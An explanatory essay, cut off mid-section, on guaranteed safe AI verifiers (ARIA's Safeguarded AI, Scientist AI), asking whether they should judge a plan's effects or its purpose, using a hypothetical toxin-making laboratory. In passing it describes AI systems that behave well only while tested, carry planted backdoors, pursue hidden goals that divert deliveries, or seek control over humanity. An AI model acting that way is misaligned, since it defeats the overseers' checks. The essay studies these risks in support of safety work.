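# Should a safety verifier judge what an AI plan is for, or only what it does to the world?

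## What a safety verifier judges, and whose purpose is in question

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that place a mathematical check between an AI system and the world. The AI system proposes a plan, and a separate component, the verifier, lets it through only if a proof or a comparable calculation shows that the plan's predicted effects are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has paid for work on the idea since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme.

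Researchers have written a good deal about how a safety verifier could work, but much less about whether it should judge only a plan's effects. A verifier could examine only what a plan would do, or it could also examine the plan's purpose and refuse a plan whose effects look tolerable but whose aim does not. The choice matters most when the same physical steps can lead to a medicine or a poison.

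### The world model, the specification and the verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions would affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement, written in the terms of the world model, of which effects or behaviours are acceptable. The verifier checks whether a plan, or the whole AI system, meets the specification relative to that model.

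Suppose an automated car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its engineers write a world model covering the car's braking distance on wet and dry road, the range of its sensors, and the speed at which a pedestrian might step off the kerb. Their specification requires that the car never hit a pedestrian and never exceed the speed limit. The verifier checks the situations the model allows and returns either a proof that the car always stops in time or a situation in which it does not.

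Dalrymple and colleagues use a self-driving car as one of their examples. The specification is a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model includes the road, the weather, other road users, and people's preferences and objectives. So even a verifier that checks only effects may need some description of what people want, because that helps predict what they will do.

A policy, π, is a rule that chooses the next action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The safety specification is a function ψ that takes a policy and a world model m and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Since ψ has no separate input for motives, a requester's reasons can change the score only if somebody writes them into the world model.

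A proof of this kind establishes that the car stays within the specification as long as the road, the brakes and the pedestrians behave in one of the ways the model allows. If the engineers left black ice out of the model, the proof doesn't cover it. Such conditional proofs are ordinary practice in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers often add a description of the environment to what they want to prove so that their assumptions are explicit.

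The gap between model and reality can also be quantified. Suppose the plan runs for n steps and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a proof shows the plan meets the specification in the model, the plan meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one in a thousand chance of error per step and a hundred steps, that lower bound is about 90 per cent, even if the proof is faultless.

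A specification can also differ from what its writers meant. "Never hit a pedestrian" permits a car to swerve into a cyclist. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses the proof-checking software Lean to study algorithms, lists this gap among its limitations. Lean checks a proof against the formal problem statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the field means by it. ARIA's second programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit those carefully. The thesis also calls for checks while the system runs, to catch observations that no longer fit the model.

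A proof covers every situation in the model, whereas a test drive samples only some. Its guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret how the AI system arrived at its plan. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for the most capable AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification can give a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. ARIA has also lowered its expectations. Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers of this kind has become less likely.

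### Five things a verifier could inspect

The things a verifier could judge range from the plainly physical to the mental. The most physical is the end state, the condition of the modelled world when the plan finishes or the time limit arrives. For the car, a good end state might be the car at its destination, undamaged, with everyone unhurt. A car that ran three red lights and was lucky reaches the same end state as one that drove carefully.

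Those two cars differ in their trajectory, the whole sequence of states along the way. Weld and Etzioni (1994) built this distinction into a planning system in *The First Law of Robotics*. Their constraint "dont-disturb" applies after every action, so no step may break a condition that held at the start. Their weaker constraint "restore" applies only when the plan has finished, and it makes an exception for changes that the user's goal requires. Under "dont-disturb", a software agent may never delete a file that has no backup, even if its user orders it to free disk space. Under "restore", it may unpack compressed files while it works, as long as it compresses them again afterwards.

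Judging only physical end states is the narrowest form of the view that a verifier should look at effects, and advocates of that view usually ask for more. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first version of the ARIA thesis, defines specifications over the distribution of trajectories. One example is a ceiling on the probability that the AI harms someone who would otherwise have been unharmed. In the diagram of its preferred arrangement, the evaluation box is labelled "Trajectory is unsafe?". Ammann likewise describes specifications as capturing which behaviours are acceptable. The objection that end states leave out damage done along the way therefore doesn't apply to either thesis.

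A plan's structure is how its steps depend on each other, including which later goals they make possible. A trajectory records that a robot fetched one object and then another, while the structure shows that fetching the first made some third thing possible. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes RuleGraph, a system for household robots that is built from language models and includes a check on plan structure. RuleGraph splits an instruction into sub-tasks, looks for hazards that arise only when sub-tasks that are acceptable on their own combine, and removes the fewest sub-tasks needed to break the combination.

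The declared purpose is the aim that the requester or the AI states for the plan. It is very easy to collect but also very easy to fake. In RuleGraph, the planning component explains how its plan avoids each harm. RuleGraph withholds this explanation from the component that judges the plan, so that a persuasive account cannot get an unsafe plan approved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, likewise argues that an agent's fluent account does not confirm the requester's authority, the permission for each action or the side effects, among other things that need checking between a request and its result.

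The last kind is inferred purpose, which an observer attributes to a plan from its steps, its context or the reasoning that accompanies it. RuleGraph also relies on inferred purpose, keeping a sub-task only if, in the context of the complete instruction, it has a legitimate purpose of its own and no harmful outcome. So one working system checks both the purpose of the request and what the plan does. Taheri and colleagues report that no attack succeeded on either of two benchmarks, and that the robot completed its task in 98.57 per cent of cases on one and 83.51 per cent on the other, a set of 97 long instructions. These figures are for all five of RuleGraph's agents working together, so they do not measure how much either check contributed. RuleGraph's judges are also language models, and their conclusions are not proofs.

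Inferring purpose has a limit that better software alone does not remove. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures intention in autonomous agents from the outside. Without a model of an agent's beliefs, it claims only that the agent shows evidence of intending something, and it quantifies that evidence.

### A chemistry laboratory

In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs an automated chemistry laboratory, and a verifier must approve each plan before the equipment carries it out. The system proposes making three 40-gram batches of a toxic intermediate, a compound that chemists will then turn into a medicine. The safety specification sets a limit of 100 grams per batch. Each batch is well under that limit, but together they total 120 grams.

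In the benign version, the product goes to a manufacturer that turns all of it into the medicine, while in the harmful version it goes to someone who means to poison people with it. Every laboratory step is the same in both, including the reagents, the temperatures, the order of work, and the sealed containers at the end.

If the world model covers only what happens inside the laboratory, the verifier receives identical inputs in the two cases and, by the definition of ψ, must return the same verdict, however careful the specification is. If the model also covers the delivery and what follows, the two cases become different trajectories, and a verifier that checks only effects could in principle tell them apart.

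Dalrymple and colleagues lean towards the longer model, since their definition requires it to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. The model must then include the recipient. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, they suggest that the model can list a set of things a person might do, and the specification must hold for every one. If that set includes poisoning, both the benign plan and the harmful one fail, unless something in the delivery chain physically prevents the poisoning.

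### Whose purpose?

The plan's "purpose" can mean three different things: what the requester wants, what the AI system is pursuing, or what the plan is suited to achieve.

A plan's purpose depends on what people want, and often several people with different aims are involved. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) separates the user's aims from those of the organisation that deploys the agent, the role the agent fills there, and the agent's developers. The paper treats the organisation, role and developers as trusted sources and judges the user's aims against theirs. In the laboratory, a verifier would check whether a customer's order fits what the company set the laboratory up to do, which is a narrower question than whether the customer is a good person.

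What an AI system is pursuing is a fact about the system, and it can differ from what anyone asked for. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a formal definition of intent by Ward and colleagues, on which an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as content with another course of action, had that course guaranteed the outcome. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), in a discussion of legal intent, quotes a plainer test that works for both people and machines, on which an agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without that effect. The manufacturer who ends up with no medicine and the poisoner who ends up hurting nobody have both failed, even though both received their 120 grams.

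What the plan is suited to achieve depends on its steps and chemicals, not on who places the order. This sense of purpose is closest to the effects view, whose advocates already use something like it. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, describe a system that screens DNA and other genetic sequences before a machine makes them. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept those that could serve human health. The toxic intermediate would fit both descriptions.

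A check on one of these purposes can pass while another is badly wrong. Suppose the customer is an honest manufacturer, but the AI system sends one of the three batches to a different address because of an unnoticed goal it picked up in training. A background check on the customer would find no problem. If instead the customer is lying and the AI system does exactly what it is asked, even a perfect inspection of the system's goals would find only obedience. Testing what the laboratory steps are suited to achieve would give the same result in both cases and in the benign one, because the compound can always do either job.

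Careful record-keeping helps with part of this. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a way to tie an AI agent's action to a recorded intention, such as a payment to a named recipient. The system can detect if the recipient is changed later, but without further information it can't tell if the recorded recipient was wrong from the start. An order form for a toxic intermediate has the same weakness.

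Few authors have argued directly for either answer to the main question. One argument for judging effects alone is that people can test a claim about effects without taking anyone's word for it. Another is that outsiders can read and dispute the specification, which Dalrymple and colleagues count among the main benefits of their approach. Checking the AI system's own aims would require a reliable way to extract them, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even beliefs are hard to extract from a system whose workings nobody can read.

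The case for also judging a plan's purpose starts from the two laboratory plans. A quantity limit can't separate them, because any limit strict enough to stop the poisoner also stops the manufacturer from making medicine. Knowing who placed the order, and why, may distinguish the two sooner than any model of what a stranger will do with a parcel.

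## Specifications written only in terms of outcomes

To judge a plan without asking what it is for, a verifier needs a definition of harm that refers only to the world. In version 1.1 of the Safeguarded AI thesis, Dalrymple writes out his ceiling on the risk to people who would otherwise be unharmed. He sets it at 1 in 10,000 and compares the AI controller with one that does nothing. In symbols:

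E ω∼Ω ( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one complete way that everything outside the AI's control might turn out, including whether a pump fails and when a technician walks past. Ω is the collection of all those ways, with their probabilities. S marks the place for a controller in the world model. S ↦ AIController puts the AI system there, and S ↦ DoNothing puts in a controller that never acts. Given a controller and one ω, the model produces a single trajectory.

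Harmed(v) is true if person v comes to harm in that trajectory. ∃v:V means "there is at least one person v", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". So the expression in the outer brackets is true for a particular ω if at least one person is harmed when the AI acts but would not have been if the AI had stayed idle. E averages over all the ω, counting true as 1 and false as 0, which gives a probability.

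Suppose one technician works in the chemistry laboratory, a solvent drum in the storeroom is leaking, and there are 100,000 equally likely scenarios. If the AI does nothing, the fumes hurt the technician in 50 of them. If the AI follows its plan to seal the drum and then run the synthesis, the technician is hurt in 12. In 5 of those 12, the technician would have been hurt even if the AI had done nothing, so the formula counts only the other 7. That gives a probability of 0.00007, which is below the limit of 0.0001, so the plan passes.

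Now suppose the drum would have hurt the technician anyway in only 1 of the 12. The count rises to 11 and the probability to 0.00011, so the plan fails even though it still cuts the technician's overall risk by about three quarters. This happens because the formula doesn't subtract the injuries a plan prevents from the ones it causes. The formula also counts each ω once, no matter how many people are harmed in it.

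Nobody can run the same afternoon twice, once with the AI and once without, so nobody can observe how many of the 12 cases overlap with the 50. Good injury records could establish both totals, but those totals are compatible with any overlap from 0 to 12, and so with either verdict. The verdict therefore depends on the world model's estimate of the overlap.

The do-nothing baseline works for a laboratory that can safely stand idle, but much less well for an AI system that already runs a power grid. Doing nothing there might cause a blackout, and almost any plan looks harmless compared with a blackout. The formula also allows neglect, since an AI system that notices the leaking drum and leaves it alone counts as having harmed nobody. Dalrymple covers usefulness separately, through specifications of task success.

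The formula works on trajectories, so it counts harm along the way. It also counts harm from steps that are individually harmless, provided the model shows their combined effect. Dalrymple also wants the limit to hold for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, so a plan that is too dangerous when started in one laboratory fails even if it is very safe in the others.

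In a revision from August 2024, Dalrymple changed the sample predicate from "Harmed" to "Injured", which is easier to define but leaves out harms such as fraud. Dalrymple also added regret calculations to the tools a specification might need. These measure how much worse a choice turned out than the best alternative. Ammann still uses the same form of specification in the May 2026 thesis, where one example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

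All these versions model the AI controller as a function from what it observes to what it does. Two controllers that would act identically in every situation therefore get the same score, even if they are pursuing different things.

### What a specification may contain

Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to use a much richer language than one formula suggests. Specifications can include temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. In the laboratory, it could express the rule that the fume hood must be running before anyone opens a vessel and must keep running until every vessel is sealed. A probabilistic version could require the rule to hold with probability 99.9 per cent. Specifications may also contain counterfactual queries, such as the comparison with doing nothing, and hyperproperties, which compare several runs of a system. A typical hyperproperty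 is that what an outsider can see never depends on a secret.

When a concept is hard to define by hand, the paper allows a specification to use a neural network that has learned the concept from examples. A rule could then limit the probability that a patient is in distress, with a trained network determining what counts as distress. The rule's logic stays readable, but part of its meaning depends on a network that people may not be able to interpret.

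This language can also express purpose. If a network can learn to recognise distress, engineers could train another to recognise a suspicious order and include its output in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention truthfulness as something people might want to require, and truthfulness depends partly on what the speaker believes. So people who write a specification only in terms of outcomes are choosing to do so, since the mathematics would also permit other kinds.

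The paper's one firm restriction is that a specification can't be an unbounded score. It must be possible to satisfy completely, as with "Make 120 grams of the medicine, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone", so that the AI system has no reason to continue once it has done so. If the specification were "Make as much of the medicine as possible", the system would always have some reason to take over another laboratory.

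Written measures of harm are usually stand-ins for what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A measure may track harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so when a capable system searches for plans that score well on it. A bounded specification reduces the pressure on the measure but doesn't remove it, because a plan can still pass because of a gap in the wording.

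### Why the verifier can ignore the AI's aims

Because the proof covers a plan's effects, Dalrymple and colleagues don't have to specify how the AI system was built or whether anyone can interpret it. This is a good argument for leaving purpose out, and the main one.

Tests may miss an AI system's hidden aim, because the system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. In the extreme case the paper describes, somebody has planted a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger. A check on the system's aims would have to find the hidden aim or backdoor, while a check on effects only has to establish that the plan stays within the limits in every situation the model covers. Dalrymple has similarly argued that checking behaviour against a formal specification can rule out bad behaviour, regardless of which theory of the AI's inner workings would explain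 it.

An untrusted AI system can even write the proof. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a small program can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues put the program's size at a few hundred lines of human-written code. If the AI submits an invalid proof, the checker rejects it, whatever the AI's reasons for submitting it.

The same idea works while a system is running. In one arrangement Dalrymple describes, the verifier must show before every action that a backup controller could very probably return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't show this in time, the backup takes over, since the proof from the previous step already covers recovery from the current state. The procedure is the same whatever the main controller's competence or intentions.

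The paper gives the example of engineers who want to ensure that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. They would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm can depend on all sorts of facts. They could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful. The world model could then be much less detailed, but the engineers would have to extract the chatbot's beliefs from a black box, which is difficult.

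The two rules also permit different mistakes. If the chatbot sincerely recommends a herbal remedy that reacts badly with the user's heart medicine, it breaks the rule about harm but not the rule about belief. A check on the chatbot's aims would have to extract even more from the same black box than a check on its beliefs, because the chatbot might expect its advice to hurt someone without aiming to hurt them.

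All this supports ignoring the AI system's aims, but it gives much less reason to ignore the aims of the customer who asked for the plan. Once the toxic intermediate leaves the laboratory, its effects depend on what the customer does with it, and the customer's purpose is evidence about that.

Dalrymple writes that success in the programme's machine-learning work would reduce accidents but also "substantially facilitate AI misuse", and he proposes that a diverse board decide what to publish or release. The August 2024 revision says that specifications within the programme should focus particularly on harm caused from within the system. This leaves the institutions around the verifier largely responsible for asking what people want the technology for.

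### Harm as the crossing of a boundary

Before the ARIA programme, Dalrymple proposed a plan called the Open Agency Architecture, which rested partly on the hope that a specification could be fairly short. He conjectured that there is a set of features of finite trajectories, simple enough for people to understand, that would very probably ensure humanity's survival if they all stayed near zero. Each feature is zero when there is no violation and more negative for worse violations. He also conjectured that existing or foreseeable technology can keep the features near zero. He called these claims together the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, "deontic" meaning concerned with duties and prohibitions.

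The hypothesis requires much less than a complete account of human values, though much more than a ban on killing everyone. No feature's value can exceed zero, so an AI system can satisfy all of them and stop. But the hypothesis is only about preventing catastrophe, so a list of features could be enough to save humanity and still miss a customer who poisons a family.

Dalrymple hoped to define many of these features through boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written question-and-answer exchange under his online name, he agrees that he mainly means the boundaries around humans, and to some degree around animals, plants and institutions. He wants to formalise rules against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation.

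One possible mathematical definition of a boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking further out. For a person, the blanket would include the skin and the senses. A knife or a poison crosses it from outside, but an ordinary cancer mostly develops within it. Dalrymple has accepted that a system built to protect boundaries would not prevent cancer deaths. He also agrees that clean air and water would probably need their own specifications.

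Boundaries let us define harm in the two laboratory plans without mentioning motive, because the poison crosses the victim's boundary whether the poisoner acts from hatred or for money. But boundaries don't help the verifier foresee the poisoning if the world model covers only the laboratory.

Protecting people's boundaries becomes a problem when they want others to cross them. Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. A system that simply protected boundaries would stop the surgeon, and the patient could do nothing about it. He says that the richer boundary protocols proposed by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch would be strictly better if they worked, but that he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics.

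A verifier can usually distinguish a surgeon from an attacker with the same knife by checking for consent, without knowing what either intends. Whether the patient agreed, to what, and whether they later changed their mind are facts about the trajectory that a world model can represent. The specification could require that no blade cross anyone's skin unless that person has agreed to the cut beforehand and hasn't withdrawn consent. This rule would prohibit a kind surgeon from operating on an unwilling patient but allow a surgeon who dislikes the patient and only wants the fee to perform the operation the patient agreed to.

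Purpose matters again when it is part of what the patient agreed to. Suppose a patient accepts an extra incision because the surgeon says it is needed to check for more tumours, when the surgeon really wants to practise a technique. The patient agreed to that exact cut, but on a false account of its purpose. To judge whether the consent was valid, the verifier would need to know whether the surgeon's stated purpose was true. So consent is mostly another fact to include in the model, but in some cases its validity depends on someone's reasons.

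Other cases are difficult because people disagree about where harm begins. A commenter on the exchange asks when a baby gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much of a toxin someone may give another person before it counts as a violation. A little alcohol seems fine, and so does the carbon dioxide in one's breath. The commenter suggests that some boundaries, such as property rights, have to follow local law and custom. None of these questions depends on what an AI plan is for, so adding a purpose check would not settle them.

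### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also judge actions by their effects, but they replace the proof about each plan with an estimate. Their design, Scientist AI, is built around the Predictor, a trained model that estimates how probable a statement is, given the data. It treats most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and the truth of the claim as a separate question. This is meant to let it explain what people write without picking up their goals.

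A guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system acts and if it abstains. It compares the two in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. If acting raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, the system withholds its output.

This is similar to ARIA's formula, with abstention in place of doing nothing, but the two can give different results. In the leaking drum example, the technician's risk was 12 in 100,000 if the AI acted and 50 in 100,000 if it didn't. The guardrail compares only those totals, so with any threshold of zero or above it would allow both versions of the plan, including the one that ARIA's formula forbids. Log-odds also measure proportional change, so going from 1 in a million to 2 in a million counts about the same as going from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. ARIA's formula would allow the first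 increase and forbid the second.

The paper uses "harmful event" in the sense of probability theory, to mean a set of ways the world could turn out, with no reference to anyone's motives. But its safety argument covers only some harmful events. Bengio and colleagues restrict it to harms that would require either many errors by the Predictor or very large ones, so that a single slightly mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause them.

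They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the risk of the harmful event above a safety threshold. To do that, it would typically have to underestimate harm again and again in a coordinated way. Their theorem says that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. To define R_shell, they sort the possible Predictors into bands according to how well they do on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training, and C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training could multiply that by no more than a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

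The proof of the inequality assumes that training doesn't increase the dangerous share too much. Bengio and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the resulting number is small. Their argument assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare in every band, that nobody has slanted the data or the Predictor's starting assumptions towards a harmful result, and that training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor may forecast the consequences of its own output, but nobody may choose between versions of it because one led to better consequences.

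That last assumption is a large departure from the 2024 paper. Dalrymple and colleagues can ignore how an AI system was built because a separate proof covers what it does. Bengio and colleagues need to know how the Predictor was trained because their guardrail depends on the Predictor's honesty. They still judge plans by their effects, but they also have to make sure that the Predictor has no purpose of its own.

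They also allow other people's purposes to count as evidence. Their examples of things that nobody can observe directly, but to which the Predictor can still assign a probability, include intentions. In the laboratory, the Predictor could estimate how likely the customer is to be planning a poisoning, and the guardrail could use that estimate to forecast harm. The theorem offers no protection here, because it does not cover deliberate human misuse of an honest Predictor. It also does not cover adversarial queries, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, or groups of Predictors that interact. It measures danger relative to the best estimate from the available data, which may miss a hazard.

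### Can anyone model the open world?

These proposals all depend on predicting what would happen. An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for that, and Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a weaker model produces a weaker guarantee. This is true, but the model would have to be very accurate. To keep the chance of model error over a hundred steps below ARIA's limit of 1 in 10,000, the error per step would have to be about one in a million, a thousand times smaller than in the earlier example. Somebody also has to know the error rate, and the most important errors may be ones nobody thought of.

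They suggest listing what people might do. This avoids assigning a false probability, but it can make the verifier refuse nearly everything, as in the laboratory case.

They next reply that the worst scenarios already require good world models. To take control from humanity, an AI system would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so it must be possible to predict the world well enough to do that. I think this argument shows less than it seems to.

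An AI system seeking control needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's own model may also be unreadable to people, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. The reply also doesn't address the poisoner, who needs the compound and a victim but no sophisticated model.

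Finally, they argue that the objection would count against every approach to safety. Any strategy relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. This argument is persuasive about guarantees but less so about ordinary precautions, because different precautions rely on different beliefs. For example, a laboratory that sells only to licensed manufacturers relies on the licensing system and doesn't need to predict what each customer would do with a parcel.

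The programme's choice of applications reflects these limits. Dalrymple looked for early uses, such as electricity grids and supply chains, where scientists already broadly understand the system and small differences at the start don't swamp the prediction. He also warns that models of crime or social outcomes can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice. Extending the world model beyond the laboratory to forecast which customers will poison people would make it a model of crime, with the same risk of hidden bias.

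Ammann is also cautious about scientific modelling, and suggests that in fields with uncertain causes, such as epidemiology and ecology, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so a proof based on one would give much less assurance that a plan is safe.

### What changed in November 2025

ARIA has since moved the programme towards problems that are easier to model. Dalrymple explained the change in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The programme had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for its workflow, including systems to help write world models and search for proofs, but ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and he now expected ordinary frontier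 models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. He had therefore come to think it more likely than not that no team would succeed in the selection.

The money and attention went to the tools. ARIA had originally intended them for controllers of physical systems, then widened their scope to include software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents that people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical infrastructure systems, such as power grids and water systems.

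There is good evidence that formal methods can work on problems like this. Ammann cites an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified software components on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by testers. A firewall also suits an outcome specification, because engineers can state which traffic may pass and prove that the software lets nothing else through, without needing a theory of what the sender wants.

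The pivot therefore did not change the form of the specifications, but it put cybersecurity first and postponed the cases where purpose matters most. Ammann lists drug supply chains, where a verifier would have to deal with what happens after a delivery, as a possible later application, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

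## Harmless steps that add up to harm

The chemistry laboratory's limit of 100 grams per batch allows three batches of 40 grams, which add up to 120. Whether a new limit would help depends on what it counts and where each batch goes after the laboratory makes it.

Suppose the engineers chose 100 grams because anyone holding more than that could poison many people, and anyone holding less could not. (Real poisons have no such neat threshold, but assuming one keeps the arithmetic simple.) The AI system could fill the order in three ways. In the storage plan, the laboratory keeps all three sealed containers until the plan ends, and the customer collects them the next day. In the courier plan, a courier takes each container to the customer as soon as the laboratory has sealed it. In the on-site plan, the laboratory turns each batch into the medicine before it starts the next, so the customer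 receives only medicine.

### Four limits on one laboratory

The batch limit is the original rule. A stock limit allows at most 100 grams of the compound in the laboratory when the plan ends. A running-total limit allows the laboratory to make at most 100 grams over the whole plan. A distance rule forbids any state that is three or fewer easy steps from serious harm.

| Specification | Storage plan | Courier plan | On-site plan |
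|---|---|---|---|
| Batch limit | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Stock limit | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| Running total | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Distance rule | refuses | accepts if the model ends at the laboratory door, refuses if it includes the customer | accepts |

None of these verdicts depends on whether the customer is the manufacturer or the poisoner. The stock limit gives the wrong result for both, since it blocks a sale to a manufacturer who collects the next day and allows one to a poisoner who sends a courier. A planner searching for any plan that passes would soon find one that uses a courier.

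The running total blocks the poisoner, but it also blocks the manufacturer and the on-site plan, in which no more than 40 grams of the compound exist at any moment. The distance rule handles that plan better because it depends on what someone could do with the compound that exists now, not on how much the laboratory has made in the past.

But the engineers have to decide how many steps from harm are too few, and they can't derive that number from chemistry. With 120 grams in the storeroom, a thief needs three steps: take the containers, open them and release what is inside. If making another batch also counts as an easy step, a laboratory holding 80 grams is four steps from harm, one holding 40 grams is five, and an empty laboratory with the right reagents on its shelves is six. A rule against coming within three steps of harm therefore blocks the third batch. Set at four, it blocks the second.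 At five it blocks the first batch, and with it the on-site plan, and at six it blocks stocking the reagents.

### Working backwards from harm

Control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as aircraft and power stations, has an exact version of the distance rule. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains it with two aircraft. Their state is unsafe when they are less than five miles apart horizontally, the minimum separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. The backward reachable set contains the earlier states that could lead to a collision despite the best possible control, so a pilot who stays out of that set doesn't have to rely on a last-second turn.

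The calculation starts at the harm and runs back in time. The state s changes according to ds/dt = f(s, u, d), where u is what the controller does and d is the disturbance, meaning everything the controller doesn't control. Engineers write a function l(s) that is zero or negative exactly when the state is unsafe. For the aircraft, it could be the distance between them minus five miles. A second function, V(s, t), equals l(s) at the deadline. The computer then calculates V for each earlier moment, assuming that the controller always acts to keep V as high as possible and the disturbance always pushes it as low as possible. The states to avoid are those where V is zero or less.

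Some versions count harm only at the deadline. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) uses one that counts harm at any time up to the deadline. A car needs this version because it could collide with something partway through the journey.

For the laboratory, the steps are separate events, so the calculation is simpler. Let R₀ be the set of poisonings. Adding every state from which one easy step leads into R₀ gives a larger set, R₁. Doing this twice more gives R₃, the set that the three-step rule forbids. R₃ includes the storeroom with 120 grams but not the one with 80 grams.

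A rule like this leaves the planner a lot of freedom. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) points out that a system may safely apply any control until it reaches the boundary of the unsafe region, where it has to steer away. Likewise, the laboratory may make its first two batches in any order and at any hour, and the verifier only has to intervene at the third.

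The laboratory's rule differs from the control theorists' set in one large way. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) defines the set as the states from which the system ends up in the unsafe region whatever the controller does. The laboratory's rule forbids states from which some series of easy steps leads to harm, even if the laboratory could easily prevent those steps. A car with good brakes, moving slowly fifty metres from a wall, is safe by the control theorists' definition, but the laboratory's rule would forbid that state because somebody could drive the car into the wall.

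*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes the calculation as a contest in which Player 1 steers away from the unsafe states and Player 2 steers towards them. In the laboratory, Player 1 is the AI system together with the locks, the alarms and perhaps a tank of neutralising agent. Player 2 is anyone who might want to poison people. If the laboratory can always neutralise the compound before a thief leaves the building, 120 grams in the storeroom is a safe state, so the laboratory may make the third batch.

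After delivery, though, Player 1 has no moves left. The customer becomes Player 2, and the calculation assumes that Player 2 will do as much harm as it can. So backward reachability does assume a purpose for the customer, and it assumes that every customer is a poisoner. This is why it rules out delivering 120 grams to the manufacturer.

### Harm after the deadline

Any calculation with a deadline misses what happens afterwards, such as a poisoning a month after the customer collects the containers.

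*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) gives two fixes. Engineers can keep extending the deadline until the set of dangerous states stops growing. The remaining states then form the largest control invariant set, where a control invariant set is one in which the controller can keep the system for ever. Or engineers can require the plan to finish inside some smaller control invariant set, and then a calculation with a deadline is enough. For the laboratory, the second fix means that the plan must end with every gram made into medicine, neutralised, or held in a store that the laboratory can keep guarding.

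In the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple wants the programme's proof language to support proofs of this sort, including barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is zero or less at the start and above zero in every unsafe state, together with a proof that nothing the model allows can push it above zero. The verifier doesn't need to simulate the next hundred years, because the function can't rise above zero in any of them.

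The harm can still happen in reality if the model is wrong. With the same one in a thousand chance of model error per step as in the earlier example, the guaranteed probability of safety falls below 1 per cent after five thousand steps. A proof that something will never happen in the model therefore gives little assurance about the world over a long enough period. The repair also means that the manufacturer loses the order, because the laboratory can't guard the compound once it has left the building. The storage and courier plans both fail, and only the on-site plan passes.

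### Harm that someone else completes

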